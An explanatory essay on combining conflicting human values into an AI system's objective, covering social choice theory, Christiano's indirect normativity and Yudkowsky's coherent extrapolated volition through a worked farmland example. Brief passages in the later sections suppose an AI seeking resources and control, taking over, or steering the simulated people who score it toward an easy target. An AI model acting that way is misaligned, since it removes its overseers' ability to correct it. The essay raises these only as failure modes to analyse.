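# Combining conflicting human values into an AI system's objective by weighted agreement

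## The problem, and an example to carry through

Combining human values into an AI system's objective means turning the values of many people, who often disagree, into one standard that the system uses to rank outcomes. This is part of value alignment, the effort to build AI systems that act in accordance with human values. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of value alignment were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. Work on combining values also draws heavily on social choice theory, the study of how a group turns its members' votes, preferences or judgments into a collective decision.

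An AI system that chooses between outcomes needs a *value specification*, a standard for judging which outcomes are better than others. "Maximise this year's wheat harvest" is a simple example. Developers can write the specification as a list of goals or rules, or they can define a procedure and have the system pursue whatever the procedure would yield, which philosophers call indirect normativity. The best-known proposal for such a procedure is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI acts on what people would agree about if they knew more and had thought longer. With either a list or a procedure, developers must decide what to do when the people whose values it reflects want different things.

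### Why one objective forces a choice

Many AI systems can avoid choosing between people's conflicting values by responding to each person differently. A chatbot can recommend a steakhouse to one user and a vegan café to the next. But when an AI that manages a river valley decides whether to drain the marsh or leave it wet, everyone in the valley lives with the same result. Even if the AI does nothing, some people will prefer that outcome to the alternatives and others won't.

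Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states that nobody has a rigorous basis for simply adding up the numbers that represent different people's values, but that an AI whose objective cannot combine several people's values can serve only one person's. If the AI is powerful enough, that person becomes a dictator.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that no set of shared "human values" is detailed enough for designers to use as an AI system's target. The more people one includes, the fewer specific preferences they all share, until almost none remain. The values they still share (justice, fairness, welfare) are too abstract to guide a decision. Even two people who name the same value can disagree about what it requires. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human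 Values*, give the example of a factory that pollutes a region and employs its residents. One person defends the factory and another opposes it, both for the good of the community.

LaCroix's point needs a small correction, because people do share some values. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* notes that nearly everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe for humanity. Such shared values rule out disastrous outcomes but don't settle ordinary disputes.

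Survey respondents can also give different answers without disagreeing. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) sorted respondents' wishes by the value they expressed. Truthfulness came first, at 49%, followed by a category covering helpfulness, friendship and love, at 23%. No respondent spoke against truthful AI; the others had different things at the top of their minds. The same data does show some conflict, for instance over AI that simulates human behaviour, which some respondents want and 5% reject. The conflict is sharper in *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset that turns answers from large cross-national values surveys into material for aligning models. If a respondent thinks bribery is justifiable, or that men should have more right to a job than women, the pipeline generates text justifying that view. The dataset's builders leave other alignment researchers to decide what to do when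 such values conflict.

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and denies that society has a single aggregate ethical view for an AI to find. His simplest illustration is a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. One person ranks three options A, B, C; another ranks them B, C, A; and a third ranks them C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the group has a preference between each pair of options but no consistent overall ranking.

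### Disagreement, ignorance and weight

It is easy to run three difficulties together here, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

A farmer wants the marsh drained and her neighbour wants it left to the herons, though they may agree on every fact about drainage and herons. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) explains that some disputes are hard to settle with facts because the parties differ over which facts matter, and how. In other disputes, the parties disagree less than they seem to. According to *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), much disagreement comes from people living in different circumstances, such as being single or having a family of twelve. Two such people can want different things for themselves while agreeing on what would be good for each of them.

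People are also ignorant of the world and of themselves. The farmer may want the marsh drained because she believes the soil under it is rich, and she may be wrong. She also may not know her own considered values, the ones she would hold after more thought. Baum shows that present values alone settle little, citing a review of 41 studies that measured how people weigh the future against the present. The discount rates ran from −6% a year, at which future gains count for more than present ones, to infinity, at which the future counts for nothing. Much of that spread seems to come from the method of measurement. An environmentalist who drives fast, for example, will appear to have different values depending on whether researchers give her a questionnaire or record her driving.

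Someone also has to decide how much each person counts. If the farmer and her neighbour still disagree after learning every relevant fact and thinking for as long as they like, someone must decide whether her income outweighs his herons, and whether the children who will inherit the valley get a say. Baum argues that designers cannot "let the AI figure it out", because any process for deciding who counts must already count somebody. For example, women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that choosing a method for combining views is also a moral decision, and that deferring to collective preferences doesn't remove the moral choices but makes them harder to see.

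CEV is attractive partly because of the hope that removing people's ignorance would also resolve most of their disagreements. The question of how much weight each person gets would then matter only for the disagreements that remained, since weights make no difference when everyone wants the same thing.

### Ana, Ben and Chloe

Suppose an AI manages a region on behalf of three residents. It can turn the whole region into farmland (P), keep a mixture of farms and wild land (Q), or return everything to wilderness (R). A higher number means the person likes the outcome better.

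| | P: all farmland | Q: mixed | R: all wilderness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Ben | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Chloe | 0 | 10 | 30 |

In this example, all three residents are well informed, the numbers reflect their considered values, and the AI knows exactly what each plan would bring about. The AI still doesn't know which plan to choose. One reasonable rule picks farmland because two of the three residents put it first. Another picks the mixed plan because nobody puts it last, and a third picks wilderness because Chloe's number for it is the largest in the table.

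### What the numbers mean

Each row of the table is a *utility function*, a set of numbers that represents one person's preferences over outcomes and over gambles between them. A ranking alone isn't enough to produce the row, because it doesn't show how far apart the outcomes are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the standard way to measure these gaps, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. The person considers a gamble between the best outcome and the worst, and the odds are adjusted until the gamble seems exactly as good as the middle outcome. Ana is indifferent between Q for certain and an 80% chance of P with a 20% chance of R, so Q is four-fifths of the way up her scale. Chloe would trade a certain Q for any gamble between R and P with more than a one-in-three chance of R, so Q is only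 a third of the way up hers.

The relative spacing carries information, while the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Double each of Ana's numbers and add 1, and her row becomes 21, 17, 1. Q is still four-fifths of the way from bottom to top, and she still makes the same choice between any two gambles. In general, if *u* represents someone's preferences, so does

*u′* = *a·u* + *b*

for any positive *a* and any *b*. Temperature behaves the same way: Celsius and Fahrenheit put zero in different places and use degrees of different sizes, and they describe the same weather.

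Chloe's row in the table would describe the same preferences if every number in it were multiplied or divided by ten. So her 30 does not show that she cares three times as much about wilderness as Ana does about farmland. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* compares this mistake to equating an A in differential equations with an A in basket weaving. Anyone who adds up a column must first say what makes one of Chloe's units comparable to one of Ana's.

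Some philosophers would object to adding values together at all. Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (2025) concludes that, if he was right, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. Chloe might then be unable to say what chance of wilderness is worth giving up a guaranteed mixed plan. Standard decision theory assumes that she can, an assumption called completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on this assumption for very unlike options, such as teaching two more people to read and helping two more people live to sixty. The table simply assumes completeness, which a real system could not do.

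A *weight* is the number that multiplies one person's values when a rule combines everyone's values. Giving Chloe a weight of 2 turns her row into 0, 20, 60. Measuring her utilities in units half the size would have the same effect, so a weight means little until someone fixes the scale.

An *aggregation rule* takes several people's values and returns one collective ranking or choice. "Do whatever Ana wants" is an aggregation rule, and so is majority vote. If three people each vote for one of two alternatives, there are eight possible patterns of votes, and a rule can assign each pattern one of three results (either alternative or a tie). Under the formal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, there are therefore 3⁸ = 6,561 different rules, most of them absurd.

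The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule that works from rankings alone can meet five modest demands together: accept any set of individual rankings, always return a consistent collective ranking, respect unanimous preferences, compare two options without regard to a third, and let no single person dictate the result. Amartya Sen later showed that the impossibility remains even if the rule uses utilities, which carry more information than rankings, as long as they are measured on a separate scale for each person. It can be avoided only if utilities can be meaningfully compared between people in some way, or have a meaningful zero point common to everyone.

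Arrow's unanimity requirement, called the *Pareto condition*, is that if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective choice must favor the first too. It doesn't settle any choice among P, Q and R, because Chloe's ranking is the exact reverse of Ana's and Ben's. But it does rule out some gambles, such as a plan with a three-in-four chance of ending in P and a one-in-four chance of ending in R. The plan's expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability, is 7.5 for each resident. Q gives Ana and Ben 8 and Chloe 10. All three therefore prefer Q, and a rule that chose the gamble over Q would violate the condition.

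Unanimity is worth less when it rests on error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two men who both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. There may be no single estimate of the odds that would give both of them reason to fight. An AI that honoured their agreement would be acting on their mistake.

### The parts of a complete proposal

Baum sorts the designer's decisions into standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). With utilities, aggregation breaks up into separate choices of scale, weights and rule. A proposal also needs some protection against its own failure, which brings the parts to six:

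1. **Whose values.** Ana, Ben and Chloe are in the table. People downstream, future residents and the region's animals are not.
2. **How to idealise them.** The AI might act on what Ben says today, or on what he would want after learning that intensive farming will ruin the soil in twenty years.
3. **On what scale.** Chloe's numbers run up to 30 and Ana's to 10, and someone has to decide whether that difference means anything.
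4. **With what weights.** The three could count equally, or a resident who lives off the land could count for more.
5. **By what rule.** The AI could take a vote, add the numbers up, or look for a bargain that all three would accept.
6. **With what safeguard.** If Chloe knew that the AI would add up whatever numbers people gave it, she could report 300 in place of 30. People with more power could do worse. Baum, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that they might try to change the society whose values the AI combines, through fertility policy or even genocide.

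## Defining an AI's goal by a procedure

Under indirect normativity, the AI that manages the region might have the goal "do what Ben would want if he knew all the relevant facts and had as long as he liked to think". Goals of this kind typically refer to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*). Most of the problems with them arise even for one person, before any values have to be combined, so we consider only Ben for now.

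### Why leave the goal open

The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about AI systems far more capable than people. If such a system got so far ahead that nobody could stop or correct it, the values its developers gave it would shape humanity's future, even if those values were mistaken. Mistakes are likely because human values are difficult to specify, which *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* also argues. An AI whose only goal is to maximize this year's wheat harvest would drain every marsh and exhaust the soil, because its goal doesn't include next year's harvest. Its developers could add next year's wheat, then drinking water, then the herons, but they would have to think of everything beforehand.

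Even a complete list of today's values might be a bad one to give an AI. As Bostrom writes, "we may not know what we truly want". A list that a European government wrote in 1700 would probably have permitted slavery, and a list from this century may permit something as bad. Bostrom therefore proposes a principle of epistemic deference. He argues that a superintelligence will be right more often than people on most topics, so people should leave as much of the thinking to it as they can, including some of the thinking about what to value.

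That reasoning works best for facts. A superintelligence will know better than Ben whether his soil will last, but it is much less obvious that it will know better how much a heron is worth. Indirect normativity avoids this problem by replacing the question about value with a factual question about what Ben would conclude about herons if he thought it through. An AI can be right or wrong about what he would conclude, as Ben's wife can.

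A bolder form of deference would hand moral reflection over to AIs. An essay from the research organisation Forethought considers this option and suggests that a future close to today's values would probably miss almost all the value it could have had. The essay also discusses worries that people would lose their say and that AIs might discover moral truths that humans find alien. It warns that steps to prevent a handover in the short term make it less likely that one ever happens, though critics of the handover would see that as a reason to take those steps.

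### Reflection, rightness and permissibility

Bostrom discusses several things an AI could look for, including what people would want after reflection. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes this as taking a person's present way of deciding and extending it in directions such as "What if I knew more?" Coherent extrapolated volition does the same for humanity as a whole.

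Another option is moral rightness, where the AI does whatever is morally right and uses its superior intelligence to work out what that is. Developers then don't have to choose whose reflection to use or how long it should last. Moral rightness would also offer some protection if people's considered values turned out to be nasty. In *Superintelligence 24*, a discussion Katja Grace (2015) hosted for readers of Bostrom's book, one participant preferred it for the case where what humanity would want on reflection includes a great deal of unavoidable suffering.

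An instruction to do what is right has no content if there are no moral facts. If there are, following them may require more sacrifice than people are willing to make. For example, if pleasure is the only thing of value, the best use of the matter in a person's body might be to make a device that feels more pleasure than the person does.

Under moral permissibility, Bostrom's milder version, the AI rules out everything that morality forbids and, among the remaining acts, picks the one that humanity would want on reflection. The AI could then keep Ben alive as long as doing so is permissible, even if it isn't the morally best act. The proposal still depends on there being moral facts for the AI to find.

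Bostrom also considers dividing the universe so that humans keep their own galaxy and the others are used for whatever morality recommends. One of Grace's participants replied that some moralities can't coexist even in different galaxies. Someone who thinks that only suffering matters will object to a galaxy of people struggling nobly, however far away it is, because it contains suffering. Grace also asked the group whether an objective morality would be relevant at all if people didn't care about it.

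### Christiano's formalisation

All of this leaves "after reflection" very vague. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to define it mathematically in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He said his proposal was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but that it was not an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

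The definition first has to identify a particular person without using words like "person". Researchers record how Ben's brain responds to various inputs, for instance with neuroimaging. The definition then refers to H, the simplest mathematical model that fits the recordings. If the recordings are good enough, H responds to new situations as Ben would. Nobody has to find H, because the definition only has to specify which model it is.

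Next, the definition puts H in front of an imaginary computer, T, with unlimited speed and memory. The mathematical description of a Turing machine, a simple abstract model of a computer, is enough to specify T. In the discussion of *formalizing value extrapolation*, his post introducing the idea to the forum LessWrong, Christiano suggested that H might first make himself a pleasant place to work and then create colleagues, either copies of himself or simulations of other people. Together they could spend as long as they needed on moral philosophy.

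With an unlimited computer, H might start a program that never finishes, and the whole deliberation would hang. A rule that stops any program after a million years of running would catch careless mistakes. But the group will eventually want to run computations longer than any fixed limit, and no general test can determine which programs will finish.

At the end, the group outputs a single number, say between 0 and 1. Some summaries, such as *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, have the simulated brain output a whole utility function, which is easier to picture. Christiano's version works more like an exam mark. Inside T, the group can simulate the outside world, including the AI, and see how the AI behaves. They can even watch it reasoning about them. If they approve, they output a high number. The AI's utility U *is* that number, and the AI picks the action *a* that makes its expected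 value as large as possible:

choose *a* to maximise E[U | the AI does *a*]

The AI can't change anything in T, since T doesn't exist. It has to reason that if it floods Ben's village, an accurate simulation of it floods the village too, and the group gives it a low mark. Some theories of rational choice don't let an agent reason this way, so the proposal depends on building an AI that does.

The AI also never runs the deliberation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which can be defined in one line but which nobody could count. Mathematicians can still estimate that number, because the prime number theorem implies that about one in every 9 × 10²⁹ numbers below the limit is prime. Similarly, the AI might be fairly sure that the group would disapprove of torture without being able to calculate U.

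### Asking people who will exist

The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, returned to indirect normativity in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report truthfully what it knows even when people can't check. The report replaces the imaginary computer with an AI that keeps people safe while they go on living and thinking. For each future the AI might bring about, a person today picks a slightly later version of himself in that future whose judgment he would trust more than his own. That version picks a later one, and so on. The last version's verdict determines how much the AI values that future.

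Christiano made the change mainly because an AI could be capable enough to seize power and still be unable to reason about something as abstract as H and T. The new definition depends only on questions that such an AI should find easy, namely simple predictions about people and predictions about the future that any AI seeking power would have to make anyway. A lesser reason was that H, alone with an infinite computer, lives in conditions so unlike anyone's real life that he may reach conclusions Ben never would.

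One problem with the chain is that it may lead to a future that the AI thinks very unlikely, and an AI can gain power without being good at predicting unlikely futures. Christiano's answer was to delegate only to people very similar to those who will actually exist. Another problem is self-interest. Suppose the last Ben realises that the AI made a terrible mistake early on. If he reports it, the AI will steer towards a different future and he will never exist, so he might prefer to keep quiet. Christiano granted that it wasn't clear how to handle this, though he thought many other ways of defining values had the same problem, or avoided it only by being vague about what "values" means.

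### Acting before the answer is known

With either definition, the AI has to act long before it knows what the deliberation would conclude. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano defines the utility of a possible world as how good he would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection". An AI that is unsure of that judgment can still treat it like any other unknown. It lists the possible answers, gives each a probability, and works out the expected utility of each action:

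EU(*a*) = *p*₁*u*₁(*a*) + *p*₂*u*₂(*a*) + …

Here *p*₁ is the probability that reflection would yield the first answer, and *u*₁(*a*) is how good action *a* is if that answer is correct.

Suppose the AI serves only Ben and thinks there is a 60% chance that, on reflection, he would want the marsh drained, and a 40% chance that he would want it left wild. Draining is irreversible. The AI could also wait ten years to learn more about what he would want. Waiting reduces utility by one point in either case, and for now assume that it reveals for certain which he would want.

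| | He would want it drained (60%) | He would want it wild (40%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain now | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Leave wild for good | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Wait, then choose | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Waiting is worth much more than draining at once, even though the AI thinks Ben would probably choose to drain. The AI waits because it expects to learn something and because draining can't be undone, not because a rule requires caution. If it were 95% sure that Ben would want the marsh drained, draining at once would be worth 9.5 and the AI would go ahead.

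Waiting is also better only if the AI learns enough from it. If ten years of study pointed to the right answer only 80% of the time, waiting would be worth 8 − 1 = 7, still more than the 6 from draining. At 70% the two options would tie, and below that the AI would drain.

An unstated assumption in the table is that ten points in one column are worth ten points in the other. If the Ben who wants the marsh wild cared on a scale up to 30, like Chloe, leaving it wild for good would be worth 12 and would beat draining it now. So one person's possible conclusions raise the same problem of scale as several people's actual values. Christiano's limit of 0 to 1 caps how much any one conclusion can count, but that doesn't show the cap is fair.

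In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano extends the proposal by having the reflection judge actions instead of whole worlds. The reflection would then also settle what it means to choose well under uncertainty, so developers wouldn't have to. He argues that the reflection only needs to be as wise as the AI itself, because an AI can't be guided by consequences it can't foresee. He is less sure that an AI's internal structure would suit this kind of goal.

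An AI that keeps its options open may seek money, computers and control over other people, because these are useful whatever Ben turns out to want. According to *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"*, designs like Christiano's seem to need superhuman power before they can solve their philosophical problems, so nobody could test them safely, and it's unclear why they wouldn't cause a disaster in the meantime. One commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation* feared that the AI might use up the whole universe computing the answer. Another replied that an AI clever enough to see that taking over would serve its goal is probably clever enough to see that it should do so without destroying anything. Even if that's right and the marsh survives, the AI would still have taken over.

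### Can the AI make sense of its goal?

The numbers in the example are made up. A real AI would have to arrive at a figure like 60% by reasoning about H and T, and it might not be able to.

A commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation* sharpened this worry with a thought experiment in which a cryptographic hash replaces the brain recordings in the definition. The hash is a short code that identifies the recordings but can't feasibly be turned back into them. The definition still picks out H, because a search through all possible recordings would find the matching ones. People who know whose brain was recorded can still say that H would condemn torture, but an AI that has only the definition can't. So it isn't safe to assume that an AI can make every inference that people can.

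The reply in the thread was that the AI can use people's understanding. If it notices that humans are good at predicting each other, it can imitate how they do it or ask them. The objector didn't see how asking would work when nobody can define "torture" precisely enough for the question. That part of the objection is weaker now, because the AI in the thought experiment had to build its idea of a human being from brain scans, while a language model trained on a great deal of human writing can discuss torture without a formal definition.

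Besides knowing about people, the AI has to connect that knowledge with a particular mathematical object, and to care about that object rather than something that resembles it. Christiano's later version makes the connection easier by asking about people in the ordinary world, but it also depends on the AI answering truthfully. Getting truthful answers is the problem the Alignment Research Center set out to solve in its report.

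### Trouble inside the deliberation

An AI that understood its goal perfectly would aim for a high number from H and his colleagues. Since they may be simulating the AI, it could influence them through its behavior, for example by acting in whatever way would lead them to settle on a target that is easy to achieve. One commenter thought this a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

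The standard reply is that H should keep the AI out of the deliberation. It would take no outside input, and nobody in it would simulate the AI until they knew how to do so safely. This helps, but it can't last forever, because if the number depends on the AI's behaviour, the people choosing it must eventually look at that behaviour. Another commenter described the arrangement as a trade. The AI, which cares only about the number, makes the real world good, and the people in T, who care about the real world but can't act in it, give the AI a high number in return. But a trading partner can also make threats, and the people in T would need a way to deal with them.

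H could also go wrong without the AI influencing him. If someone locked Ben in a box for a century to answer one moral question, he might go mad or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that H isn't in a box, since unlimited computing power lets him make his surroundings as pleasant as he likes. But commenters imagined H using that power to create an attractive companion, then further pleasures, and putting off moral philosophy indefinitely. His early choices about where and with whom to live would affect all his later ones. To do better, he would have to build a stable society of simulated people while keeping his own values from drifting, and one commenter thought this far too hard for one person.

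A subtler problem is that H would soon realize he is hypothetical, because he has an infinite computer and nobody in the real world does. Christiano accepted that someone who discovered he was hypothetical might change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter. If H also concluded that people should look after themselves, he might direct the AI to serve him and his simulated friends, and the real Ben would get nothing.

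Precautions could make each of these failures less likely, but people outside the deliberation can already describe ways it might go wrong. If they would reject its verdict in those cases, the verdict is evidence about Ben's values rather than the definition of them. An AI that treats it as the definition has no reason to reject a bad verdict.

### Which reflection?

Even if nothing goes wrong, there may still be no single answer to what Ben would want. For example, someone who likes the feeling of heat in her mouth may never have noticed that chilli and hot soup produce it in different ways. When she finds out, she could go on valuing the spice, the temperature, both or neither, and her original preference doesn't determine which.

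The philosopher David Sobel found a deeper problem in ideal-adviser theories, which hold that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of that person would want for them. To compare a farmer's life with a hermit's, the adviser has to know what each is like from the inside. But a hermit's experience depends partly on not having lived a hundred other lives. An adviser who remembers all those lives can't know the hermit's life as the hermit does, and one who forgets each life before starting the next can't compare them.

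The actual Ben, or whoever builds the AI, has to choose how to idealise him. The ideal Ben can't make this choice, because someone would first have to decide which ideal Ben to ask. There can be good reasons for choosing one procedure over another. For example, almost everyone would trust a conclusion Ben reached after a night's sleep over one he reached under torture. But in harder cases, the result has authority because somebody chose the procedure, and a different procedure might have given a different result that could just as reasonably be called Ben's.

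*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* finds such choices throughout Christiano's proposal. Developers must decide whose brain to model, at what age, in what environment and for how long. They must even decide whether H gets hungry. Hunger makes people less generous and worse at thinking, but people may need to know how hunger feels in order to care about those who suffer from it.

These choices wouldn't matter if every reasonable option led to the same values. The essay accepts that nearly everyone who thought for long enough might find the best values, but it rejects staking the future on this. There is no evidence to justify that risk, since nobody can run the deliberation from even one starting point. Getting close to the right values might not be enough either, because an AI that pushes hard towards slightly wrong values can end up far from where the right ones would have led.

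Other proposals leave more to the AI than Christiano's does, or less:

| Goal | What developers settle | What they leave to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A written utility function | What is valuable, and how much | How to achieve it |
| The sum of everyone's present preferences | The ethical theory, including the adding up | What people prefer |
| Ben's verdict in Christiano's 2012 version | Whose brain, in what environment, with what output | What he would conclude |
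| Coherent extrapolated volition | A general description of the reflection | How to carry it out, and what results |
| Whatever is morally right | That morality is the target | All of moral philosophy |
| "Be nice" | Almost nothing | What the words mean |

Proposals further down the table give developers fewer chances to write their own mistakes into the goal, but they require a more capable AI and give engineers less guidance about what to build. "Be nice" is hardly a proposal at all, because an AI that could follow it reliably would already have solved the problem. Every proposal in the table still leaves some decision to the developers. Even if they build nothing and let future generations decide, they are choosing to let whoever holds power in the meantime shape what those generations want.

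Whose brain to use would be the hardest of these choices to defend in public. Chloe has no obvious reason to accept a future that Ben designed, however long he thought about it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* suggests simulating many people, possibly everyone, and looking for a consensus among them, which is close to Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal.

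## Weighted agreement in coherent extrapolated volition

An AI that follows coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) acts on the wishes people would share after reflection. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) treats agreement on a wish as a matter of degree, which depends on how many people have the wish, how strongly and clearly they have it, and how much opposition it meets. The AI may do more when there is more agreement.

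### Extrapolating one person

Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he guesses wrongly and asks for box A. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is to take box A but his *volition* is to have box B, and that handing him box A wouldn't really help him. Here the AI only has to correct one mistaken belief.

Harder cases need bigger changes to the AI's model of Fred. The AI imagines him knowing more, thinking faster (which Yudkowsky stretches to include thinking better), and being more like the person he wishes he were. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and claims he is protecting Steve's victims. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he is actually motivated by hatred of Steve. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. The AI predicts that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so it leaves the murder out of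 his volition.

Finally, the AI predicts how Fred would change if he grew up further with everyone else, because people's values develop through argument and friendship. Yudkowsky doesn't want to know what Fred would conclude in isolation, which is how Christiano's H starts his deliberation.

Each change takes the model further from the real Fred and gives the AI more room for error. Yudkowsky suggests three measures of how far to trust the result:

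- **Spread** is unpredictability. There may be a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow, depending on chance events or on things the AI can't compute.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. If Fred gets a banana he won't want it, and if he doesn't get one he'll complain.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the volition to Fred as he is now. At a short distance he would agree as soon as he heard the explanation. At a medium distance he would need long education and argument, after which it would seem obvious. At a long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

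The diamond is a short-distance case and the murder is a medium-distance one. Imagining Fred as a better person always risks adding distance, but it can increase or decrease spread. If he doesn't know what kind of person he wants to be, that uncertainty affects hundreds of his other decisions and increases spread. But spread can decrease, because Fred may be torn between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City when a nicer Fred would predictably move to Australia. Yudkowsky called the three measures ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more principled.

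The AI may find a population easier to predict than any one of its members. It could be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with a proposition without being able to tell whether a particular person would.

### How agreement adds up

Yudkowsky calls the degree of agreement *coherence*. It goes up when more people actively support a wish, and when they support it with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. It goes down when more people actively oppose the wish, though muddled opposition counts for less. Spread and muddle among the supporters also lower it.

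*Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) points out that coherent extrapolated volition doesn't require people to agree about everything. The name has misled people on this point. In a remark quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky explains that "coherent" is an instruction to the AI to "only act on the coherent parts", not a prediction about how human values will turn out.

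In his one numerical example, 60% of humanity mildly want something but are muddled about it, while 10% are strongly and clearly against it. The 10% might be enough to cancel out the 60%. He gives no formula. Purely as an illustration, suppose each side's force is its share of the population, times the strength of its preference, times its clarity, with strength and clarity running from 0 to 1:

| | Share | Strength | Clarity | Force |
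|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Minority | 0.10 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.09 |

The minority has 1.5 times the majority's force, although it is outnumbered six to one. The other 30% of people have no preference, so they add nothing to either side. But the strengths and clarities are invented, and small changes to them can change the result. If the majority's strength were 0.3, the two sides would tie, and at 0.4 the majority would win by 0.12 to 0.09.

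Strength is the hardest of these numbers to supply. In the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, Ana and Ben each prefer farmland to the mixed plan by 2 points, while Chloe prefers the mixed plan by 10. All three are perfectly clear about their preferences. If the points are comparable, the mixed plan wins by 10 to 4. But each of Chloe's points may represent a weaker preference than each of theirs. If strength instead means the fraction of a person's own scale, from worst outcome to best, Ana and Ben have a strength of 0.2 each and Chloe has 0.33, so farmland wins by 0.40 to 0.33. Yudkowsky's description of coherence fits both calculations.

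### Saying "stop" and saying "do this"

Yudkowsky uses *influence* to mean what the AI does on behalf of the goals people agree on. The AI needs less agreement to keep the world out of a narrow set of possible futures than to steer it into such a set, because ruling out a few futures leaves people free to choose among all the others. For example, if the AI stops anyone from poisoning the region's river, the residents can still farm the land or let it grow wild, but they would have little left to decide if it imposed one particular plan for every field.

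Yudkowsky thinks it should be easier "to counter coherence than to create coherence", so a win for the 10% doesn't always decide what the AI does. If they object to something the 60% mildly want, the AI drops it. If they want something the 60% mildly oppose, a lead of 0.03 probably isn't enough for the AI to go ahead.

Unreliable wishes for the AI to do something also lose force faster than unreliable wishes for it to prevent something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's unimaginably distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons no one today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is probably a good reason to stop people destroying existing cheesecakes, but he doesn't think it justifies filling people's lives with cheesecake. With invented numbers again, suppose distance leaves a wish to do something with a tenth of its force and a wish to prevent something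 with half. The 0.8 becomes 0.08 in favour of promoting cheesecake and 0.40 in favour of protecting it. An AI that needed 0.30 to act would protect cheesecake but not promote it.

The idea is that distant selves may foresee a disaster that nobody today can see. If the AI acts on a mistaken warning, people usually lose one option, but if it obeys a mistaken command, they could lose every other option.

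However, the AI has to tell a "stop" from a "do this", and often there is no obvious way to do so. If the region is wild today, Chloe can ask the AI to prevent farming, while Ana has to ask it to bring farming about. If the region is already farmed, Ana is the one who can say "stop". The asymmetry therefore favours whatever would happen without the AI, which may be bad. Yudkowsky himself would like people to no longer age, weaken and die. One could describe an end to ageing as preventing billions of deaths or as steering humanity into a very particular future, and the AI would need far more agreement under the second description.

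### A procedure that can replace itself

Within two days of writing the essay, Yudkowsky decided he had mixed up two purposes, and he added a correction to the text. One was to describe a "Nice Place To Live", a world that people might enjoy while an AI acted on their shared wishes, perhaps with a few background rules simple enough for everyone to learn. The other was to describe an *initial dynamic*, the procedure the AI starts with, which only has to find out what people want to replace it with.

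He concluded that the rules about coherence and influence belonged mainly to the Nice Place To Live. They might still appear in the initial procedure, but only if they didn't make it too hard to change.

Yudkowsky worried that an initial rule requiring compromise could become permanent. If the programmers start with a rule that 90% of people must agree before the AI changes anything important, including its own rules, 80% of people might decide after more thought that a different rule would be better. They couldn't adopt it, because changing the 90% rule would also take 90% agreement, and humanity would be stuck with the programmers' first guess. Yudkowsky said he would like to live in a world that required compromise when people write rules, but not when they write the rules for making rules. He therefore wanted a side that won strongly enough to be able to rewrite the initial procedure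 entirely.

In rough outline, the rewriting would start with the programmers building a procedure good enough to answer very complex questions about what people would want. They may spend years improving it. The AI then uses it to work out what procedure people would want for extrapolating their wishes or, more generally, what code humanity wants the AI to run. The answer might be an improved version of CEV, a constitution, a legislature, or nothing at all, in which case the AI shuts itself down. If the AI installs a new procedure, it can ask the question again.

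The programmers' choice of starting procedure would still matter. Different starting procedures might settle on different final procedures, each the best by its own standards. Yudkowsky didn't mind this, as long as people ended up with a good place to live. But that condition assumes a standard of "good" that all the possible outcomes meet, and the AI can judge them only by its procedure.

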